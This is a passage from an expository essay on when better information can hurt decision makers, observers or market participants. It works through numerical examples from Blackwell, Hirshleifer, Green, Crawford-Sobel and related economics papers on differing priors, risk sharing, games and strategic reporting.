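| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The theorem covers any pair of tests in which one is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. Let E_O stand for the observer's expectation before the test. If his prior mean is above the decider's, then

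her prior mean ≤ E_O[her posterior mean, worse test] ≤ E_O[her posterior mean, better test] ≤ his prior mean

He expects her view to move towards his, at most reaching it, and to move further when the test is better. Kartik and colleagues also show that both people expect a better test to leave a smaller gap between their views. In the example, the gap starts at 0.3, and he expects it to shrink to 0.22, while she expects 0.19. A particular result may not narrow the gap. After a flag, their views are 0.8 and 0.5, so the gap is still 0.3.

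With two states, such as safe and dangerous, the theorem always holds. With three or more, it requires that one person's prior lean consistently towards higher states compared with the other's, and that better results point consistently towards higher states. Alonso and Câmara give an example in which a test breaks the second condition. A policy's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and a bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician's probabilities for the three are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. The bureaucrat's are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7 and works harder than he would if he shared her beliefs, which suits her.

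She expects a trial that reveals the exact benefit to lower his average effort to 1.1. A trial that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 would lower his effort to 1.5 if it is and raise it to 1.83 if it is not. She gives the second outcome a probability of 0.90, while he gives it 0.60, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. The less informative trial moves him further from her belief, and she prefers it to both no trial and full disclosure. Alonso and Câmara prove that, with at least three states and an action that depends smoothly on the expected state, some trial benefits the observer for almost every pair of priors.

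An observer can expect a test to move the decider's belief towards his own and still expect to lose from it. In the earlier case where both parties had the manager's payoffs, his prior was 0.5, hers was 0.3 and the test had quality 0.7. He expected the test to raise her average probability of danger from 0.30 to 0.33, but he also expected to lose 0.1. The higher average didn't help him because she already held by default, so only a clearance could change what she did. The test's value to him in that case is 0 up to q = 0.5625, where it drops to −0.38. It then follows 2q − 1.5 and becomes positive above 0.75. The graph has the same form as that of the observer who shares her prior and loses 9 from a dangerous release.

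Alonso and Câmara assume that both parties agree on how likely each test result is in each state. Any result then multiplies both parties' odds of danger by the same factor, so either person's posterior can be worked out from the other's without knowing anything about the test. They also show how to rewrite a difference in priors as a difference in payoffs. If the observer's payoff in each state is multiplied by the ratio of his prior for that state to hers, he ranks tests the same way using her prior as he did using his own. If his prior probability of danger is 0.5 and hers is 0.3, his gain of 1 from a safe release becomes 0.71 and his loss of 3 from a dangerous one becomes 5. He therefore behaves like someone who shares her beliefs but whose loss from a dangerous release is seven times his gain from a safe one. Alonso and Câmara warn that such converted payoffs are often hard to defend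 on economic grounds, but the conversion explains why someone's preferences among tests may not reveal whether he differs from the decider in values or in beliefs.

When the decider adjusts her action gradually, the average belief matters more. Return to the bureaucrat whose effort is the square root of the benefit he expects, where the policy either works (1) or does not (0) and he thinks the chances are even. The politician's expected effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that the policy works:

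| Her probability that the policy works | No trial | Quality 0.7 | Quality 0.9 | Perfect trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

A politician wants the most informative trial she can get if she is confident in her policy, but the least informative if she privately doubts it, because the bureaucrat is then already more hopeful than she thinks he should be. Kartik and colleagues show more generally that if the observer's payoff is a concave function of the decider's expectation, and the decider's prior is more favourable than the observer's, the observer prefers less informative tests among those that meet the theorem's conditions.

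They also derive a consequence for voluntary testing. A seller knows something about his product's quality and can pay for a public test before buyers set a price. Only sellers who are confident enough take the test, so buyers raise their estimate of quality as soon as they see that a seller has chosen to be tested. The least confident of these sellers knows that this estimate is higher than his own, and he expects a more accurate test to correct it by more. A better test is therefore worth less to him, and fewer sellers take it. A monopolist that sells certification at a given price and wants as many customers as possible would offer the least informative test available.

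All this assumes that the two parties agree about the test. *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (2026) considers disagreement about which signals are likely to appear, and contrasts it with the disagreement over priors that Alonso and Câmara study. In the release example, such a dispute can leave the cautious observer worse off than any shared estimate of quality would. Suppose both parties have a prior of 0.3, but the manager believes the test's quality is 0.7 and the observer believes it is 0.55. She releases what the test clears, and he expects to lose 0.83. If she also believed the quality was 0.55, she would ignore the test and he would lose nothing. If instead she believes it is 0.55 and he believes it is 0.9, she ignores the test and he misses a gain of 0.36.

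### What survives of Blackwell's ranking

A more informative test can still help the manager and never hurts her, as long as she sees the result and the products do not change in response to the test. Blackwell's theorem does not cover the observer, because it is about usefulness to people who act on what they learn and the observer takes no action. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) uses the theorem to settle when information always benefits the receiver of a message. It leaves the sender's side open because the sender is not a decision maker, so the same method would not work for him.

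The observer can still learn from the theorem how a better test changes the beliefs he faces. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) defines a signal as more informative if, for any prior, it spreads the posteriors further apart without changing their average. With a prior of 0.3, raising the quality from 0.7 to 0.8 moves the two posteriors from 0.16 and 0.50 to 0.10 and 0.63. Whether the observer prefers the wider spread depends on the shape of v, his expected payoff as a function of the shared belief.

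If v is convex, the observer ranks tests as Blackwell does. If v is concave, he ranks them in reverse, like the politician who shares the bureaucrat's even odds. If v is a straight line, he is indifferent. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) applies this to a principal who pays a mediator to run an experiment. The payment has to cover the mediator's cost and what he could get elsewhere, less whatever he expects to gain from the results. A mediator with a straight-line payoff needs more money for a better experiment only if it costs more to run. One with a concave payoff needs more even when the cost is the same, because better evidence lowers his expected payoff.

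The cautious observer's v fits none of these cases. It slopes down to −1.5 at the manager's threshold and then jumps to 0. Spreading the posteriors hurts him when it moves one from above 0.25 to just below it. It helps him when it moves one from below 0.25 to above it, or pushes a low one further down. He can therefore gain from noise. If someone reversed three results in eight at random, a test of quality 0.7 would become one of 0.55, the manager would stop responding to it, and with a prior of 0.3 the observer would recover the 0.32 he was losing.

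Elias Tsakas and Nikolas Tsakas study this sort of noise between a sender who designs a signal and a receiver who acts on it. In their working paper, *Noisy Persuasion* (2018), they find that more noise often benefits the sender, though not when the noisy channels being compared have a similar basic structure. The published version, *Noisy persuasion* (2021), gives the exact conditions under which a sender gains from a more informative channel when there are only two messages.

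Ranking tests by their value to the observer requires more detail about the decision than Blackwell's ranking uses. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) looks for such a ranking in a setting where a biased agent may go ahead with a project even when he believes it may fail, and where only some of the information about the project is verifiable. Making the unverifiable information more informative in Blackwell's sense can reduce welfare, because it may encourage the biased agent to act in cases where the designer wants only an unbiased agent to do so. The paper finds that a stricter kind of improvement, which makes agents more convinced overall, is beneficial when applied to the unverifiable information, because the biased agent becomes more fearful and the unbiased one more confident. The same improvement in the verifiable information is not guaranteed to be beneficial.

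## When others react to what the decider has learned

In the earlier examples, the observer lost because the manager acted on the result by her own standards. The manager can also lose from a truthful test if other people know about it. Lenders, customers or competitors may change how they deal with her once they hear that she has a result, and she can't undo their reaction by ignoring what she learned.

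### News that arrives before people can insure

Two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and exactly one of them will lose it. Neither knows which, and each is equally likely to lose. Both dislike risk, and each farmer's utility is the square root of income. If they agree beforehand to split the surviving crop, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of 7.07.

If a public test reveals whose crop will fail before the farmers can make this agreement, the lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share, so one gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each farmer's expected utility before the test is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the test is worth −2.07 to each of them. Each would pay up to 25 of their 50 to prevent it, because a certain income of 25 also has a utility of 5.

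The farmers can't ignore the result and take their default action, as a lone decider could, because both must agree to share. *The Value of Information*, a paper on risk-sharing markets, makes the general point that Blackwell's ranking of tests can fail when the result changes which actions are available.

A less accurate test does less damage. Suppose it predicts which farmer will lose the crop and is right with probability q. The two farmers can still share the risk, but on terms that reflect the new odds, so the farmer predicted to lose gets 100(1 − q) and the other gets 100q.

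| Test quality | Expected utility of each farmer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.07 |
| 0.7 | 6.92 |
| 0.9 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 5.00 |

Both farmers therefore rank tests in the reverse of Blackwell's order. *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off in competitive risk-sharing markets if total demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth. That person would be indifferent to the information. In the example, a single owner of both farms would have 100 whatever the test revealed, so an analyst who looked only at the total would miss the harm.

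Hirshleifer made the original argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He showed that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state of the world before they trade. But the test does no harm if the farmers sign their agreement first, and Hirshleifer thought it more reasonable to assume that people have already made such arrangements by the time news arrives. The result also assumes that nobody can use the news to produce more. If a warning lets people redirect their investments, that gain has to be weighed against the loss of insurance.

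Hirshleifer also described one reason people pay too much for public information. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Several owners each believe their own horse is fastest and expect to win $90 by betting on it. No owner would pay for the race alone, but they will split the cost.

Later work qualifies the result. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (2020) finds that when insurance contracts are hard to enforce, better signals still reduce welfare if only the private or only the public signals are informative. Galanis (2016), in *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness*, gives examples in which people are unaware of some possibilities, and public information helps some of them at the expense of others.

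### Genetic tests and insurers

Genetic testing raises the same problem. Suppose a woman has an income of 100 and a 10 percent chance of carrying a gene for an illness that would cost her all of it. Her utility is again the square root of income. An insurer that breaks even charges 10 for full cover, which leaves her with 90 whether or not she falls ill. She can take a perfect test before she buys cover, and the test's value depends on what the insurer knows.

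| What happens | Her expected utility | Value of the test to her |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 9.49 | – |
| The insurer sees the result | 9.00 | −0.49 |
| The insurer knows only that she has taken the test | 9.00 | −0.49 |
| The insurer does not know about the test | 9.95 | 0.46 |

If the insurer sees the result, it charges a carrier the full 100, so she has no protection against the risk of being a carrier. If she takes the test secretly, she buys cover at the old price only if she is a carrier, and the insurer loses 90 on each carrier.

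If the insurer knows she has taken the test, it can work out that only carriers will apply, so it raises the price to 100 even if she hides the result. In this example, a rule that stopped insurers from asking for results would not bring back affordable cover, but a rule that made everyone buy at 10 would. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, recalls George Akerlof's similar account of used cars, where customers refuse to pay the price of a good car because they know the dealer can tell good cars from bad. Dealers can regain customers' trust by certifying the cars, but the market would also recover if dealers knew as little about the cars as their customers do.

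If early treatment helps, the test can benefit the woman even when the insurer sees the result, but only if treatment saves a carrier at least 24 of the 100 she would otherwise lose. If she can buy insurance before taking the test, she keeps her cover and any saving from treatment lowers its fair price.

In Hirshleifer's main example, information is valuable to one person who has it alone but worthless when everyone has it. Next year's corn harvest will be 200 units per person with probability 0.6, or 80 with probability 0.4, and everyone has the same beliefs, tastes and land. One person who privately learns which harvest is coming can trade at the old prices, which raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. She can raise it to 10.88 by speculating with all her wealth and then publicising what she knows. If everybody learns it at once, expected utility stays at 9.54, because prices adjust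 and identical people gain nothing by trading. Her knowledge does not change the harvest, so her gain comes entirely from other people.

### Losing a game by being known to be informed

The other party need not see the result, or even be able to infer it, for the informed party to lose. Wheeler reproduces a game by Martin Osborne that works well as a story about two firms. A manufacturer can keep its old design or switch to one of two new ones, only one of which will sell, with even odds. At the same time, a supplier decides whether to build a plant that makes parts for the old design. The supplier gets 1 if it doesn't build. If it does, it gets 2 when the manufacturer keeps the old design and 0 otherwise. These are the manufacturer's payoffs:

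| Manufacturer's choice | Supplier builds | Supplier doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 2 | 0.67 |
| New design that will sell | 3 | 1 |
| New design that will fail | 0 | 0 |

Without information, a manufacturer that picked a new design at random would expect 1.5 if the supplier builds and 0.5 if it doesn't. The old design is better in both cases, so the manufacturer uses it. The supplier can predict this, so it builds, and each firm gets 2.

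Suppose the manufacturer learns which new design will sell, and the supplier knows that it has learned this but not which design it is. Switching is now better for the manufacturer whatever the supplier does, so the supplier doesn't build, and each firm gets 1. The manufacturer would gain by promising to ignore the result, but the supplier has no reason to believe the promise. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* also covers the case in which the manufacturer learns in secret. The supplier then builds as before, and the manufacturer gets 3. The same information is therefore worth −1 to the manufacturer when the supplier knows about it and +1 when the supplier does not.

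Information about a rival's action can also harm the party that receives it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, discuss two firms that choose how much of the same good to make. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can see the other's output before choosing its own, the first mover produces 6 and the other firm's best response is 3. The first mover then earns 18, and the better-informed firm earns 9.

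More information can leave everyone worse off. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) retells an example in which two players guess the colour of a card, red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player says the opposite of the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and each get $2.

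### When more information cannot hurt

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who learns more can still use that strategy, so the extra knowledge cannot hurt her even if her opponent knows she has it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend this result to a broad class of zero-sum games.

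The result applies to a player's own information, but a public announcement also informs the opponent. Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, give an example in which chance selects one of two zero-sum games. The first player expects 2.50 if neither player knows which game it is, 2.79 if only she knows, 1.86 if only her opponent knows and 2.14 if both do. Knowing raises her expected payoff by 0.29 whether or not her opponent knows, but a public announcement lowers it by 0.36.

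Secrecy gives similar protection in other games, because opponents cannot respond to what they do not know has happened. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. He places both cases inside one larger game and shows that a player is no worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves. On this account, the harm comes from opponents knowing that the player is better informed, but a firm that commissions a test often cannot keep it secret.

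Yang (2018), in *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information*, notes that secrecy makes no difference in models with a very large number of small players, because no single player's action affects what the others do. Liu finds that the protection secrecy gives can fail for a player who judges options by their worst case. Such a player, like the decider in Iskandar's coin example, may prefer less information even if nobody else would know.

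*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition under which more information benefits all players. With the better information, one achievable combination of payoffs must be at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. Teams whose members have identical payoffs meet this condition. The manufacturer and the supplier do not, because the manufacturer's best outcome leaves the supplier with nothing. The paper also proves a converse. If a range of achievable payoffs has no single combination that is best for everyone, then in some game with that range a player does better with less information.

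### Secret, known and public results

Ponssard (1976), in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, extended the decision analyst's value of information to competitors. He pointed out that an experiment on nature may change how competitors behave, so a decision maker can no longer treat their actions as fixed. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, had already worked through an example in which one firm sets its price, high or low, and a second firm sees it before choosing its own. The market is equally likely to be bad or good, and the firms divide a total of 6 or 9. These are the leader's payoffs:

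| Market | Both low | Leader low, follower high | Leader high, follower low | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Good | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

If neither firm knows the state of the market, the follower does best by choosing the opposite price to the leader's, and the leader expects 3.5. The leader can commission a study that reveals the state. If the result is public, the leader sets a high price in a bad market and a low price in a good one, and the follower matches it. The leader gets 2 or 5, which still averages 3.5, so the study is worth nothing to the leader.

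If the follower knows about the study but not its result, the leader's price can reveal it. The leader can limit this by sometimes choosing the other price. It sets a low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. This raises its expected payoff to 4.05, so the study is worth 0.55. If the follower doesn't know about the study, it keeps choosing the opposite price. The leader then gets 6 in a good market and 3 in a bad one, so the study is worth 1.

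Ponssard (1979), in *The Strategic Role of Information on the Demand Function in an Oligopolistic Market*, finds that the value of a market survey falls sharply as more firms share it. Competitors who share a study to save money may therefore lose most of its value.

In the release example, keeping the result secret from outsiders would not have helped the cautious observer, because his loss comes from the manager's own decision. He can avoid it only by keeping the result from her or taking away her power to decide. The manufacturer's loss comes from the supplier's response, so the manufacturer can avoid it and still act on the result, provided the supplier never learns that the manufacturer has one. But the supplier then builds a plant for a design the manufacturer has abandoned, and gets 0 instead of 2.

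## When the observer can misreport the result

So far the manager has seen the test result for herself. Often only the observer sees it, and she has to rely on his report. Suppose he can report anything at no cost and she can't check. (An observer who can withhold a result but not fake one is in a different position, which the next section covers.)

The cautious observer loses 9 from a dangerous release, while the manager loses 3. With a prior of 0.3 and a test of quality 0.7, he wants her to hold even a cleared product, so he reports a flag whatever the test shows. She knows this, so she learns nothing from his report and holds every product. The test result was worth 0.22 to her and −0.32 to him when it was public, but it is worth 0 to both when only he sees it.

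With a prior of 0.2, the observer and the decision-maker want the same decision after either result, so the observer reports truthfully and the test's values remain 0.18 and 1.02, the same as when the result is public.

The freedom to lie can also hurt the observer. If the prior stays at 0.2 but the test's quality falls to 0.65, a cleared product has a 0.12 probability of danger, above his threshold of 0.10. He would rather she held even cleared products, so he always reports a flag. She ignores his reports and releases everything, which is the outcome he most wanted to avoid. If the result were public, the test would be worth 0.89 to him and only 0.11 to her.

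### Committing to a rule in advance

Green (1982), in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, asks how much the decider can gain from such an observer if she commits herself beforehand. Green calls her the planner and him the agent. The two share a prior, and she knows his payoffs and how accurate his test is. The model has four steps:

- She announces a rule that gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for each report he might make.
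- He sees the result and updates his beliefs.
- He reports whichever result suits him best under her rule.
- She carries out the rule, even if by then she would prefer to do something else.

She can find her best rule without considering every way he might lie. Suppose that under some rule he reports a clearance whenever he sees a flag. She can rewrite the rule so that a report of a flag leads to the action he was getting by lying. The new rule gives him no new options, so he now does as well by telling the truth as he did by lying, and she takes the same actions as before. She can therefore replace any rule that leads him to lie with one that makes truth-telling optimal and produces the same outcome.

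Let U(a, r) and V(a, r) be her and his expected payoffs from action a after result r, and let z(a | r) be the probability that she takes action a when he reports r. Her problem is then:

maximise Σᵣ P(r) Σₐ z(a | r) U(a, r)

subject to Σₐ z(a | r) V(a, r) ≥ Σₐ z(a | r′) V(a, r) for all r and r′

The constraint means that an observer who sees r can't gain by reporting r′ instead. The problem is linear in z, so a standard linear program solves it. However, a truthful report may still be useless. If the best rule is to hold regardless of what he reports, the observer has no reason to lie because his report doesn't change the decision.

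Green proves that when there are only two actions and two possible results, the decider either does as well as if she saw the result herself or gains nothing from the information. This is what happened in the release example. An observer who wants the same action after both results will always send the report that makes that action most likely, so any rule that responds to his report gives him a reason to lie. For instance, the salesman who earns 1 from every release would report a clearance every time. An observer whose preferred action changes with the result in the same way as the decider's has no reason to lie.

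With two actions and two states but any number of results, the decision-maker's best rule is either to ignore the report or to let the observer have the plan he would choose for himself. Under any rule, he will send the report with the highest chance of release when he wants a release, and the one with the lowest chance when he doesn't. She is therefore choosing only those two probabilities, and her expected payoff is linear in each. One of the extremes must be best for her: always release, always hold, or release exactly when he wants to.

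A third action gives her more room. In one of Green's examples, two states are equally likely and the result points to the true one three times in four. The payoffs are:

| Action | Decider, state 1 | Decider, state 2 | Observer, state 1 | Observer, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

The decider wants to take B when the result points to state 1 and A when it points to state 2, which would give her an expected payoff of 0.875. But the observer prefers B to A in both states, so he would always report state 1. If the decider ignores him and always takes A, her expected payoff is 0.5.

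She can do better by using C, although C is worse for her than B in either state. She announces that she will choose A if he reports state 2, and that if he reports state 1 she will choose B with probability 9/14 and C otherwise. The risk of C is just enough to stop him from reporting state 1 when the result points to state 2, and her expected payoff is 0.70. This works only if he believes her. Once he has truthfully reported state 1, she would rather choose B for certain, and if he expected her to do that, he would go back to lying.

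The decider can also get only part of the information's value. Green gives an example with three results in which the decider would get 1 without information and 5/3 if she saw the result herself. The best rule gives her 4/3, because the observer will distinguish only one of the three results from the other two.

### A better test can lower the decider's payoff

Green shows that a decider who relies on a biased observer can be worse off with a more informative test, even if she adjusts her decision rule to the test. His example has two actions and two equally likely states, and can be read as a decision about whether to release a product. The decider gets 2 for releasing a safe product and 4 for holding a dangerous one, while the observer gets 4 and 2. Both get 0 for a wrong choice. The decider therefore wants to release if the probability that the product is safe is at least 2/3, and the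 observer wants to release if it is at least 1/3.

The coarse test has two results. The fine test splits the "poor" result into "mixed" and "bad", so it is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

| Test | Result | Chance of the result | Probability safe | Decider prefers | Observer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Good | 0.50 | 0.75 | Release | Release |
| Coarse | Poor | 0.50 | 0.25 | Hold | Hold |
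| Fine | Good | 0.50 | 0.75 | Release | Release |
| Fine | Mixed | 0.25 | 0.50 | Hold | Release |
| Fine | Bad | 0.25 | 0 | Hold | Hold |

With the coarse test, they agree after either result, so he tells the truth. Releasing a good product gives her 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and holding a poor one gives her 0.75 × 4 = 3, for an average of 2.25. His average is also 2.25.

With the fine test, they disagree about mixed products, and he will report them as good. By Green's theorem, she can either ignore him or give him his preferred plan. He prefers to release good and mixed products, which gives her 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 and him 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. She also gets 2 if she ignores him and holds everything.

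| Arrangement | Decider | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| No test, hold everything | 2 | 1 |
| Coarse test, observer reports | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Fine test, decider sees the result | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Fine test, decider follows the observer's plan | 2 | 2.5 |

The fine test would be worth no more to her than the coarse one even if she saw the result herself, because she would hold both mixed and bad products. Only the observer benefits from the extra detail, which he uses against her. She would pay up to 0.25 for his coarse test and nothing for his fine test, so she would pay up to 0.25 to keep him from replacing the coarse test with the fine one.

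She may find that hard to prevent. If he secretly gets the fine test while she still releases everything he reports as good, he raises his payoff from 2.25 to 2.5 and lowers hers to 2. So besides asking for the coarse test, she needs some assurance that he can't see the finer result.

Green also proves that if both tests have only two possible results, the decider does at least as well with the more informative one, however many states and actions there are. The more informative test moves the two posteriors further apart. An observer who preferred to report truthfully at the less extreme posteriors still does at the more extreme ones, so any rule that led to truthful reports with the worse test also does with the better one, and the decider makes fewer mistakes.

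The test in the release example has two results, so better quality can't hurt the manager, but it may not help her until the observer becomes willing to tell the truth. With a prior of 0.3, the cautious observer always reports a flag until the quality reaches about 0.79, when the test's value to her jumps from 0 to 0.37. Raising the quality from 0.70 to 0.75 is worth nothing to her, but raising it to 0.80 is worth 0.38, more than twice the 0.16 it would be worth if she saw the result herself. A decider who pays for a biased observer's equipment may therefore sensibly refuse a small improvement and pay a lot for a larger one.

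*Advice and Competence* (2025) describes similar tensions in politics between the competence of an adviser, such as an expert bureaucracy, and the quality of advice a leader can expect.

### Better information that hurts both sides

In Green's example, the observer gains from the fine test because the decider accepts his plan, but she is only just willing to. If she got 5 instead of 4 for holding a dangerous product, she would get 2.5 by ignoring him and 2.25 by following his plan, so she would ignore him. With the coarse test she would get 2.625. The fine test would therefore leave her 0.125 worse off and him 1.25 worse off, because his payoff would fall from 2.25 to 1. John Riley describes a case with this structure in a comment published with Green's paper.

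Andrew Postlewaite's comment, in the same volume, gives a different example, in which both parties lose even though the decider keeps using the observer's reports. The example has four equally likely states and four actions. Postlewaite states the payoffs as inequalities, and the numbers below satisfy them. The decider's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
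|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| B | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 8 | 8, 0 |
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

A coarse test shows only whether the state is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). Both parties then prefer A for the first pair and B for the second, because that choice gives each of them an even chance of getting 8. The observer therefore tells the truth, and each party expects 4.

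A fine test, which shows the exact state, ends this agreement. In every state, one of A and B benefits the decider and the other benefits the observer, so he would lie about any report that she used to choose between them. They still agree about C and D. If she takes C in states 1 and 3 and D in states 2 and 4, each gets 3. She can do slightly better by committing to take A instead of C, and B instead of D, with probability 3/11, the highest at which he would still tell the truth. She then expects 3.55 and he expects 2.18, so both are worse off than with the coarse test.

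Both parties would agree to use the coarse test if they could. But Postlewaite points out that once the decider uses only A and B, the observer gains by secretly learning the exact state. The arrangement can therefore fail just because the fine test is available.

The observer can also be the only one who loses. If C and D gave the decider 6 instead of 3, the fine test would raise her payoff from 4 to 6 and lower his from 4 to 3. Ignoring the extra detail wouldn't protect him, because she sets her rule knowing he has it. He would have to convince her that he had given it up.

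### When the decider cannot commit

Many deciders can't bind themselves to a rule, so they work out what the report tells them and then do what is best for them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this case with a continuous state and action. They find that the observer reports only which of several ranges the state falls in. Under some further assumptions, the decider does better when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

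Suppose a product has a hazard level θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the manager chooses a level of safeguards, a. She wants a to equal θ. The observer knows θ exactly and wants a to equal θ + b, where b is his bias. Her payoff is −(a − θ)², and his is −(a − θ − b)².

Let b be 0.1, so an observer who sees a hazard of 0.3 wants safeguards of 0.4. If the decider believed exact reports, he would report 0.4. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, and he would then exaggerate more, so no exact report can be credible. He can still credibly report whether the hazard is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". She sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for low and 0.65 for high. When the hazard is 0.3, the 0.4 he wants is equally far from these two levels. He therefore prefers the low report when the hazard is below 0.3 and the high report when it is above,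 so he tells the truth.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the general rule for the cutoffs θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b at 0.1, the two ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges would not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other two would have lengths 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than 1. When b reaches 0.25, two ranges don't fit either, and his reports carry no information.

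The next table compares several arrangements when b is 0.1. Losses are the average squared distance from what each party wants.

| Arrangement | Decider's loss | Observer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Observer knows the exact hazard and reports "low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Decider commits to follow any recommendation | 0.010 | 0 |
| Decider commits to follow recommendations up to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
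| Observer knows only which quarter of the scale the hazard is in | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Decider sees the exact hazard | 0 | 0.010 |

The decision maker does better if she commits to following the observer's recommendations, because he then has no reason to exaggerate. His recommendations are still biased, but a small fixed bias harms her less than a vague report does.

She does even better, without any commitment, if the observer's instrument shows only which quarter of the scale the hazard is in. If it is in the second quarter, she will set safeguards at 0.375 if he tells the truth and at 0.625 if he claims it is in the third. He wants 0.475, which is closer to 0.375, so he tells the truth. His bias is too small to justify so large an exaggeration. Both parties lose less than when he knows the exact hazard, so she would pay to have him use the cruder instrument. As in Green's example, she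 would need to be sure that he wasn't secretly using a finer one.

Green and Stokey (2007), in *A two-person game of information transmission*, also study a decider who can't commit, and allow the parties to differ in their priors as well as their payoffs. They too find that better information may not improve welfare, and they give conditions under which it will.

So far, the observer has been getting his information for free. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) has him choose how much to learn and pay for it, and finds that he then passes on everything he learns. He would waste money by paying to distinguish between two hazards if he was going to describe them the same way. The decider still gets a coarse report, but the observer hasn't learned anything more detailed.

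Even an observer who always wants the same action can be useful. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer and earns 1 from selling either one. If he had only one product, he would always praise it, and she would ignore him. With two, he can truthfully say which is better, because he doesn't care which one she buys. When the value of each product and the value of not buying are all equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, his advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

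A second observer can help too. Suppose two observers see the same state, and both dislike a particular action whatever the state is. The decider can take that action whenever their reports disagree, so neither observer gains by lying if he expects the other to be honest. If she can't commit to this response in advance, the action must also be reasonable for her under some belief about the state.

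### Checking the facts before asking

A decider who distrusts the observer might investigate before asking him. Mark Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* studies when this helps. The observer knows the state exactly and chooses a message after the decider's investigation, which is public. The decider gains from what she finds out, but her findings may also change what he is willing to tell her.

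If the message matters to her only for the information it carries, and the parties settle on the pattern of communication that is best for her, prior fact-finding never hurts when there are only two states. It also never hurts when she has only two actions and messages cost him nothing. With three states and three actions, it can. In Whitmeyer's counterexample, which can be read as a story about a supplier and a buyer, the supplier's product has low, medium or high quality. He gets 1 from any order and 0 from none. The buyer's payoffs are:

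| Buyer's action | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small order | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| No order | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prior probabilities are 1/4 for low quality, 1/4 for medium and 1/2 for high. In the best pattern for the buyer, a supplier with a high-quality product says "good", one with a low-quality product says "poor", and one with a medium-quality product sometimes says one and sometimes the other. The buyer places a large order after "good" and a small one after "poor". A supplier with a low-quality product admits it only because he still gets an order, and she is willing to place that order only if enough of the products described as poor are medium quality. Her expected payoff is 67/52, or about 1.288.

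Suppose she first runs a public test that is equally likely to change the probability of low quality to 1/12 or to 5/12, while medium stays at 1/4. At 1/12, the same pattern works and she expects 1.596. At 5/12, there are too few medium products to make a small order worthwhile after "poor", so the pattern no longer works, and the best remaining one gives her 0.962. The average is 1.279, slightly less than she would get without the test.

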